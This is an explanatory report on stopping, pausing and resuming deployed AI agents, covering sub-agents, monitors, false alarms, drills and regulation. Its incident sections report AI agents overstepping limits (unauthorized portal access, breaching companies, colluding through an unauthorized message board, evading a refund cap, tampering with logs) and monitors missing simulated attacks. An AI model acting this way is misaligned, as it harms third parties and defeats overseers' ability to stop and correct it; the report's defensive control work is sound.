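Like the in-application stop button described earlier, a pause that lets the agent finish its current ticket suits maintenance or a weak suspicion that something is wrong. It also suits an exhausted budget. A mistaken pause does little harm, so operators have less reason to hesitate. *A remote control for your agents* (2026), from Restate, a company that makes software for long-running tasks, describes an operator pausing every run of a support agent because a customer database needs maintenance. The runs later continue from where they stopped.

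A hard stop is better when letting the agent continue could do more damage than interrupting it. If an attacker is directing the refund agent, letting it finish could cost another £100, whereas an interrupted ticket might take an employee ten minutes to sort out. The same applies to an agent deleting records or sending private data to a stranger. But if an agent is moving stock between warehouses, stopping it between the removal and the delivery could be worse than letting it finish both.

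The company can combine the two by blocking new payments at once but giving the harness thirty seconds to finish its records before ending the process, as in the order of stops recommended earlier. If an attacker may control the model, the harness should copy the result from the payment system into the ticket without running the model again. The time limit matters because some agents work on one task for hours and might not reach a safe point soon.

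The EU AI Act, as Perez quotes it, also says that the stop procedure for a high-risk system should let it "come to a halt in a safe state". The refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act, but the distinction between stopping and stopping safely is still useful, since cutting the power at the wrong moment would stop the agent in an unsafe state.

### Undoing a completed step

Once an action has taken effect, a company may be able to offset it with a compensating action. If the refund agent has reserved a replacement toaster and booked a courier, an employee can release the toaster and cancel the courier. Software engineers call a long job a saga when each of its steps has a compensating action. If the job fails partway through, these actions can offset earlier steps.

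Compensation doesn't erase what happened. The company could ask the customer to return an extra £20, but the customer may already have spent it. If the agent has sent an email, the company can only send a correction. *Atomix* (2026) therefore proposes holding back irreversible actions until the rest of a job is ready to complete. If somebody cancels the job before then, the software discards the held actions and compensates for the reversible ones where it can. For the refund agent, this would mean sending the customer's email last.

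A compensating action is also a new action that needs permission and can fail. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for it. This matters after a kill switch is used, because an agent that has lost its credentials can't cancel its own courier booking. The company needs an employee or a separate repair account that can cancel it.

Other agents make this harder, because undoing one agent's work may require coordination with others working at the same time (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, 2026). For example, the agent that reconciles refunds may already have entered the £20 in the accounts. There also seems to be little research on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it coded offered any way to roll back changes.

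Zhu and colleagues tested software that helps an agent recover from unfinished work. It tracks every outcome consistent with the evidence and blocks any action that would be unsafe in even one of them. They gave two models 58 simulated recovery problems in total, first with only the evidence and then with a planner's advice. The models provably finished 9 problems without the advice and 30 with it.

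In a separate test without models, simpler methods completed 28 of 37 problems, the same number as the planner. A company could probably start with fixed rules, such as checking the payment, waiting and reusing the key. But both tests relied on a complete description of how each service could fail, which companies rarely have. Zhu and colleagues therefore mark some outcomes as unknown and pass them to a person.

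### Sub-agents that keep working

An agent may have started other agents before an operator stops it. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* criticizes standards that treat shutdown as ending a single program, because "killing the parent does not recall the children". These child agents may have their own keys, processes and unfinished tasks.

When a user explicitly stops a parent agent's run in OpenClaw, the stop also cancels its sub-agents and their sub-agents. If the parent merely finishes or runs out of time, they continue. Commands that an agent deliberately started in the background keep running even after an explicit stop. When OpenClaw can't cancel everything, it reports an error with the number of sub-agents that stopped and the number that didn't, which is more useful than only confirming that it received the stop order.

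A company can prepare for such stops by limiting what a parent passes on. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes that a child's permissions, budget and lifetime should never exceed its parent's:

$$P_{\text{child}} \subseteq P_{\text{parent}}, \qquad B_{\text{child}} \leq B_{\text{parent, remaining}}, \qquad t_{\text{child}} \leq t_{\text{parent}}$$

P is the set of permissions, B is the budget and t is the time when access expires. If the parent starts several children, their combined budgets must also fit within the parent's remaining budget. These limits keep a forgotten child from running forever, but they don't stop it immediately.

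One faster method ties a child's credential to regular proof that its parent is still running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits the idea to an earlier system, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. If a child needed new proof every minute and made one write every five seconds, it could make about 12 more writes after its parent stopped. But a parent's crash would also stop children that are doing useful work.

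Stopping all of an agent's children can disrupt other agents when the children have more than one parent. *VERA* (2026) gives the example of a task agent authorized by both a scheduling agent and a billing agent. Suppose a refund agent and a delivery agent both use a helper to book couriers. The operator cancels the refund agent's task, revokes its token and ends its process, but the refund agent has already put a booking in the helper's queue. The helper will still make that booking, and shutting down the helper to prevent it would stop all the company's deliveries.

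Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, solve this by recording every set of approvals that would be enough to justify a permission. If either agent R (refunds) or agent D (deliveries) can authorize the courier helper, the record is

$$S = \{\{R\}, \{D\}\}$$

When the operator stops R, the software removes every set containing R. The set {D} remains, so the helper can keep working for the delivery agent. If a job required approval from both agents, the record would be {{R, D}}, and stopping R would leave it empty.

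The software also has to deal with jobs that the refund agent has already queued. It first prevents the refund agent from authorizing anything new, then tells each receiving system to refuse work that depends on that agent. It can't relabel the refund agent's courier booking as the delivery agent's, because the delivery agent never requested it. Finally, the software reports whether the refund agent's authority is closed, still partly active, or unknown, and it never counts a missing answer as success.

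Zhu and Wang tested this with small scripted cases, not real service providers. Cancelling a task or withdrawing its authority at the source did not stop a scheduled action, but the receiving system rejected the action once it also had an order to refuse that authority. If an outside service can't report or block pending work, the company would not be able to tell whether that work had stopped.

For a temporary pause, the company may not want to revoke the children's credentials. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it may use now. The helper could keep its credential while the gateway refuses the refund agent's bookings, which makes it easier to restore normal operation later.

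### What waiting agents should do

Agents that depend on the paused one need a signal that it is paused. Otherwise, they may treat its lack of response as a technical fault and keep retrying, or proceed as if its work were complete. Kelly, also writing for Waxell, describes a kill as several operations in separate systems, including suppressing completion notices that waiting agents might act on.

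In the company with twelve agents, the reconciliation agent could prepare the rest of the day's accounts and mark the refund total as incomplete, but it should not close the accounts just because refunds have stopped arriving. The agent that updates customer records can continue with changes of address, but should hold any update that depends on whether a refund went through. Zhu and colleagues similarly allow independent parts of a task to continue while one result remains unknown.

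Each waiting agent also needs a deadline. If the refund agent is still paused after an hour, the support system could send its tickets to employees. The company shouldn't automatically give the tickets to another agent, because that agent may have the same fault or repeat refunds already in progress.

### Resuming the agent

MuleSoft claims that its restore command returns an agent to the exact state it held before the freeze, without manual data repair. That is convenient after a false alarm of a few seconds. After several hours, the old state may be out of date because the customer has replied, an employee has closed the ticket or the payment has gone through. The agent then needs current information as well as its earlier work.

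Before restarting the refund agent, the company should do the following:

1. Check every unfinished payment, message and courier booking, and record the result.
2. Fix the fault, or narrow the agent's permissions if the cause is still unclear.
3. Issue a new credential and check again whether the agent, its user and the task still justify each permission.
4. Have the agent read the current ticket and order again.
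5. Let it handle one ticket under supervision before reopening the queue.

A harness can cause trouble by repeating saved work. Khan found that two versions of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, restart the interrupted step, so a refund made earlier in that step can be issued twice. Three other frameworks kept the completed work. Restate records completed steps in a journal and reuses their results instead of rerunning the steps. The £20 refund would still need an idempotency key, because the hard stop came before the harness recorded the payment as complete.

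A paused agent may also resume with outdated permission, such as a manager's approval of a refund that the manager has since rejected. OpenClaw records who authorized a task but doesn't treat that record alone as authorization. After a restart, it checks the user's current role and access and investigates uncertain tool results before continuing an interrupted task. Tasks that somebody deliberately stopped don't resume automatically.

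The platform also needs to give the model an accurate account of the interruption. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* could report a request to the model as denied by the user when the stop had only withdrawn it. A resumed refund agent might then reject a valid claim on the false premise that a manager had already denied it.

Gulf News recommends agreeing in advance who may approve a restart. The engineers may know they have repaired the software, but not whether the finance department has found all the wrong payments. Approval from both seems sensible for the refund agent. A delivery agent that paused only for database maintenance could restart once the engineers finish.

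The system should also record why an agent is paused, so that fixing one problem doesn't restart an agent somebody stopped for a different reason. *Disable or re-enable an agent in a space*, from the office software company Notion, describes a response with separate fields for whether an administrator has disabled the agent, whether the agent will run, and why it is paused.

If an administrator disables an agent and the workspace then exceeds its credit limit, enabling the agent again clears Notion's administrative block, but the agent remains paused for lack of credits. The response reports this status.

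Notion handles the reverse case less well. If an agent is already paused because of a credit limit, Notion rejects an administrator's request to disable it and says to resolve the credit problem first. An agent that somebody no longer trusts could therefore start running again when new credits arrive, before the administrator disables it. It would be safer to store each reason for a pause separately and let the agent run only when all of them have been cleared. Agents also share the workspace limit, so one agent's spending can pause others.

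### When the switch itself fails

A kill switch that checks every call can bring down the whole platform if it fails closed, as OpenAI's Control Room does. Google had a similar failure on June 12, 2025, though it didn't involve a kill switch. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) explains that Service Control, which authorizes requests to Google's APIs, crashed repeatedly, and other services could no longer get that authorization.

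The crash began with a policy change that contained blank fields. According to Google's report, quoted by Willison (2025), the change spread worldwide within seconds. Google had introduced the underlying code region by region, but the faulty part did not run during that rollout because no policy triggered it. In the copy of the report published by Ventrata, Google says it will isolate such checks and make them fail open, so requests can continue when a check breaks.

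If the checking service at the company with twelve agents is unavailable for 0.1% of the year, or almost nine hours, failing closed would lose about 105 hours of agents' work. If some agent is under a stop order for three days a year and outages happen at random, the two would overlap for about four minutes a year on average. A refund agent that kept running despite a stop order could send about 52 refunds in that time, worth up to £5,200. On these rough figures, failing closed is cheaper if an hour without one agent costs the company less than about £50.

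However, an attacker controlling the refund agent would have a good reason to disable the checking service just when the company tried to stop the agent. For payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, failing closed is therefore usually worth the interruption. Agents could still read orders and prepare drafts if this doesn't require access to especially sensitive data.

The gateway can reduce the damage further by keeping its own copy of the list of stopped agents. If the central service fails, the gateway still blocks those agents and lets the others continue low-risk work. The central service can't send the gateway new stop orders during the outage, so operators need another way to stop an agent, such as ending its process directly.

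Stop orders also need a different path from ordinary policy changes. The company can try a new refund limit on one agent first, which might reveal a fault like Google's before it affects the other eleven. But a stop order has to take effect everywhere at once, so it should contain as little as possible, ideally just the agent's identifier and the instruction to refuse its calls.

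## When to stop an agent, and who decides

Even a fast stop order depends on a person or a program first noticing a problem and deciding to send it. Specialists disagree about which of the two should decide, and about whether stopping an agent is usually the right response.

### Problems that go unnoticed for weeks

When CrowdStrike announced its kill switch, Ariel Parnes, chief operating officer of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". An Australian case supports him. On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into the Medicare portal without authorization and opened private files as well as public ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI discovered this on August 11, when it reviewed its models' past activity, and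 told the Australian government on September 10. The authorities said the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data. The intrusion went unnoticed for 54 days, and by then the run that needed stopping had presumably ended.

Other companies have been just as slow. Mitiga's chief operating officer lists two more cases in a TechRadar opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* On July 18, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip that went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. According to the article, companies typically keep their logs for 90 days. A victim with that policy would have had six days left to consult the relevant logs when OpenAI's notice reached Australia, and would have already lost them when Google confirmed the breaches.

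These incidents happened during AI developers' own training and testing, so they don't show how long a shop would take to notice bad refunds. The shop will hear from customers who are owed money but may not hear from those who were refunded too much. TechRadar's article recommends learning what activity is normal in the systems an agent acts on, then setting alerts for deviations. The payment system could compare the number and total value of each hour's refunds with the usual figures, using records that the agent can't edit.

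People can also misread an alert. After the September incident in which OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop a training run, the company found similar cases that its monitoring had rated less severe than expected. According to Mediafax, some alerts were also misinterpreted. If an agent had not obtained the information it was seeking, its attempt to get outside was judged to have failed, even though its requests had already reached external services. A trigger should therefore depend on what an agent tried to do, whether or not it succeeded. If the refund agent requests an administrator's key and the system refuses, the company using the agent has lost nothing yet but has good reason to investigate.

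### Automatic stops and false alarms

The argument for automatic stops is that they act faster than people. Nitin Pillai, chief technology officer of the security company Appgate, says in MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn* that staff who investigate each alert and then intervene by hand may be too slow to prevent a theft or disruption. Appgate is developing a switch that would quarantine agents when they deviate from their normal behaviour. Discussing attackers' AI tools in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems says that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a live system offline can take an hour.

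The main objection is that automatic stops also interrupt honest work, and they do so more often than a monitor's accuracy suggests. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and five of them go wrong. A monitor catches 80% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. Each day it stops

$$5 \times 0.80 = 4 \text{ bad runs} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9{,}995 \times 0.01 \approx 100 \text{ good runs}$$

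Only about one stop in 26 is justified, because good runs vastly outnumber bad ones. This may still be worthwhile. If H is the average harm that a justified stop prevents and C is the cost of a false one, the automatic stop pays for itself when

$$4H > 100C, \quad \text{or} \quad H > 25C$$

If an employee on £18 an hour needs ten minutes to sort out each false stop, C is £3, so a justified stop has to prevent at least £75 of harm. Preventing a series of £100 refunds sent every five seconds would meet that threshold, but preventing one mistaken £60 refund wouldn't.

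The company could instead make the monitor less sensitive. If it then caught 60% of the bad runs and flagged 0.1% of the good ones, it would stop three bad runs and about ten good ones a day. The more sensitive setting catches one more bad run a day but also stops 90 more good ones, so it is better only if catching that bad run prevents more than £270 of harm. The company might reasonably choose the more sensitive setting for an agent that can delete records and the less sensitive one for an agent that drafts replies.

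A second check on the flagged runs can also help. If it confirmed 90% of the real problems and only 5% of the false alarms, five false stops and between three and four justified ones would remain. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes, but a misleading explanation from the agent could fool both.

The 80% in this example may also be optimistic. Axios reports that Anthropic tested a monitor on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitor missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to catch, but a company should test its own monitor before relying on it.

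A false alarm does more damage when it is hard to reverse. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that on April 18, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, a Latin American fintech company. Belo's chief technology officer complained publicly, and more than 15 hours later he announced that Anthropic had restored access after what was apparently a false positive. The suspension affected employees' accounts, not individual agents, but it disrupted the company's internal work. An automatic pause that a person on duty can lift in two minutes would be much easier to justify.

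MeriTalk describes keeping a person in charge of mission-critical systems so that false positives don't cause unnecessary shutdowns. But a real fault in these systems can also do the most damage. Saul (2026), who leads the incident-response team for customers at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to prepare a "containment decision tree" for each system in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing. For the agent that schedules deliveries, the company might stop it from accepting new bookings but leave existing ones alone.

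### A deadline for human judgement

OpenAI has tried to combine human judgement with a time limit. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

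Under this rule, work can continue only with proof that the alert is wrong, so people know in advance what to do when they are unsure. Otherwise, a reviewer might wait for proof that an agent is dangerous before interrupting expensive work.

The rule applies to OpenAI's own research, not to its customers' agents. It covers training by reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as one called Sol. OpenAI also monitors all use of its more capable Astra model with tools. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight about a known incident, so it is weak evidence of how the system handles unfamiliar ones.

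The September incident happened about a month after OpenAI published the rule. If that alert had the highest priority, the teams should have paused the run about two hours sooner than they did. So a deadline also needs a named person, or a program, to pause the run when time runs out. Axios reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

A business shouldn't copy the 30 minutes without considering how fast its agent works. In half an hour, the refund agent could send 360 refunds, worth up to £36,000 at the £100 cap. It would be safer to block its payments as soon as a serious alert arrives, then give an employee 30 minutes to decide whether to restore them. Customers would wait a little longer for their money after a false alarm, but no more refunds would go out while the employee judged the case. Staffing also limits this approach. Reviewing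 all 104 daily alerts in the earlier example, at ten minutes each, would take more than 17 hours of work a day.

### Steering an agent instead of stopping it

Check Point, a security company, argues that every agent needs a kill switch but that companies should use it only as a last resort. The Finnish technology site ETN reports that Check Point distinguishes between agents that an attacker has hijacked and agents that pursue their task too single-mindedly. The company wants software to stop hijacked agents immediately, since people can't react in time, but it considers the second kind much more common. When such an agent meets an obstacle, it may use a forbidden tool, delete files or look for information in places it shouldn't. Stopping it would also interrupt useful work, such as a half-finished software migration or a customer's request.

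For those agents, Check Point proposes "agentic steering", in which software compares each planned action with the original task, allows safe actions and blocks dangerous ones. When it blocks an action, it tries to offer the agent a safe way to continue. For example, if the refund agent tries to avoid the £100 cap by splitting a £250 refund into three, the software could block the payments and suggest passing the ticket to an employee.

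Check Point tested this by comparing agents offered a safe alternative with agents whose dangerous actions it simply blocked and agents with no security controls. Offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and those agents finished their tasks almost as often as the ones without controls. ETN gives no figures, so it is unclear how many attacks still succeeded or how large the gap in task completion was. It also notes that this was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product.

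The study by Yang and colleagues described earlier gives the proposal some support. In that study, models switched to an administrator's tool because an ordinary one was briefly unavailable, and telling them to retry the ordinary tool would have let them complete the task. Check Point also warns that users may bypass security controls that too readily interrupt their work, which seems plausible given how many people already turn off approval prompts.

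Steering depends on recognising which kind of problem an agent has, and the early signs can be identical. An agent that suddenly reads fifty customer records may be trying too hard to resolve a complaint, or it may be following a planted instruction. If the software treats the second case as the first, the attacker gets more attempts. Steering also requires a check before each action, whereas a monitor that reviews logs afterwards can only stop later actions. Steering can't correct a bad refund that passes the check.

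A company can respond before it knows the cause by basing its response on the damage the agent could do next. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, who suggests watching for sudden increases in calls, unusually large requests for data and repeated refusals. The table combines these signs with the stops described earlier into one possible plan for the refund agent.

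| Sign | Immediate automatic response | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| One request above £100 | Refuse it and suggest passing on the ticket | Whether to pay that customer |
| Several refused calls in a row | Block new payments but let the agent read tickets | Whether the agent, its permissions or its tools are at fault |
| Refunds far above the usual hourly total | Block new payments and hold pending ones | Whether there is an innocent cause, such as a faulty batch of kettles |
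| Use of a key that belongs to another account | Hard stop, and revocation of both credentials | Whether anyone has stolen data, and when to restart |
| An attempt to change its logs or monitor | Hard stop and revocation | Whether earlier records are reliable |
| The monitor stops working | Hold payments until it recovers | Whether employees should take over the queue |

### Who has the authority to stop an agent

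At least five parties may be able to stop a company's agent, and they have different information and interests.

| Who | What they can stop | What they may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | The agent and its queue | Signs of an attack, or a fault that makes their own project look bad |
| The security team | The agent's identity, process and network access | The cost to customers and other departments |
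| The platform vendor | A session, an agent or a customer's whole account | Why the customer wanted the unusual activity |
| The model provider | A conversation, an account or a model | Instructions and approvals in the customer's own systems |
| The state | Whatever a law or order covers, including a whole model | Which businesses depend on it |

IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should press the stop button when AI is built into business software. Neither choice works in every case. The customer knows whether it planned 500 refunds after a product recall, but the vendor may be the first to spot the same attack on many customers. A contract can let the vendor briefly pause an agent in an emergency, provided the vendor tells the customer at once. Participants in a US government workshop called for stronger contract terms on incident notices and vendors'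 responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Inside the company, the agent's owner and the security employee on duty should each be able to pause it alone. Requiring both to agree would delay the pause, and a mistaken pause usually does little harm. Ending the run or cutting off several agents can require a more senior decision, provided somebody with that authority is available at night. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) similarly urges organisations to designate people authorised to contain cyberattacks. That advice concerns attackers who use AI, but a company whose own agent goes rogue must also know who has the authority to stop it.

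Model providers have begun to stop customers' agents automatically. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents are interpreting their instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. For some models, it can block a conversation from continuing, but only if the customer's software connects in a way that lets OpenAI recognise later requests as part of the same conversation. Otherwise, OpenAI can send an alert but doesn't stop the agent. The system doesn't cover requests made through Chat Completions, an older interface.

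OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems or flag legitimate work. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of holding each action for approval, so an action may finish before the monitor detects a concern. An alert that marks a request as paused confirms that OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may still be running. The company using the service therefore has to make sure its harness stops sending actions and doesn't automatically retry the blocked work, and an employee has to review what the agent has already done. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so the company needs another way to finish the customer's ticket.

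A government order can stop many agents at once, as happened with Fable 5. A company can't prevent such an order, but it can decide beforehand which agents may switch to another model and which should pass their work to employees.

### Stop drills

A company can test its kill switch by using it before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped acting and can no longer access systems. The article argues that an agent should have no access to the organisation's systems until it passes.

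The drill should involve several agents working together, because a drill with one agent can't show whether another will continue its work. In OpenAI's July tests, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Those were research systems with reduced safeguards, but testing them one at a time would not have revealed what they could do together.

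The company with twelve agents could run all of them in a test copy of its platform with pretend money. The refund agent would have one payment in progress, three in its queue and a helper booking a courier when the stop order arrives. It would pass if:

1. The payment system accepts no new refunds from the agent or its helper after ten seconds.
2. A copy of the agent's old token no longer works.
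3. No other agent takes over the stopped work, and no scheduled job restarts it.
4. The other eleven agents keep working at their normal speed.
5. An employee can find out what happened to the payment in progress.
6. Nothing from the stopped run resumes until an authorized person restarts it.

The ten-second limit is an example, and a company should set its own by how much harm its agent could do in that time. Employees should check the results in the receiving systems' logs, because an agent's statement that it has stopped proves very little. The company should also repeat the drill with the central checking service turned off.

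A single success is weak evidence that a switch is reliable. If it fails one time in ten, the chance that it passes n independent drills in a row is

$$0.9^n$$

A stop mechanism that works 90% of the time would pass ten drills in a row about 35% of the time. The company would need 29 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. This is practical for automated drills, which can run after every change to the software. Drills that involve people can be less frequent, but some should happen at night or during a holiday, because an employee who can't find the person with authority will delay a stop longer than any cache would.

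### What the October 2026 US practices say

On October 16, 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it says the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA describes an even narrower focus, particularly on unreleased systems with reduced safeguards.

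The agencies support automatic stops. They recommend a written policy for responding to defined situations, software to enforce it, and a way to block, contain or terminate an agent rapidly. They also call for severity scores and regular drills. The National Law Review summarises the later practices, which include automatically shutting down affected runs, pausing similar agents, and revoking any credentials the agent accessed. Before restarting, an organisation should check that its shutdown mechanisms work and that its improved controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

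The company needs to define "similar" carefully on a shared platform. A broad definition would require it to pause all twelve agents whenever one went wrong, because they share a model. If a bad refund rule caused the problem, only agents with that rule need to stop. Pausing all twelve may be justified if the model itself has stopped following its instructions.

The practices don't fully fit deployed agents. They define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. An agent that issues unauthorized refunds on its own could qualify, but not one that does so because of a prompt injection, even though the company would have to stop it just as quickly. Mitiga's chief operating officer also complains in TechRadar that the recommended monitoring covers the model, harness, host and network but leaves out identities and access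 tokens, which deployed agents use to act.

NIST plans separate guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency's road map has no deadlines, so companies will have to adapt the October practices for now.

### Legal duties for one agent and for a whole model

The stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to be able to stop a particular deployed agent. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including this one, to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but not the refund agent.

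In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to ABI Research's *License to Kill*. A Senate bill announced in September also proposes an "emergency button". Both were still proposals when IT Brew described them.

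Even if the Act passes, a developer could presumably comply by being able to shut down an entire model, which wouldn't let its customers pause one agent. Jason Rebholz, chief executive of Evoke Security, doubts that a universal switch is practical and compares it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises IT teams to control the agents they run and block outside agents from their systems.
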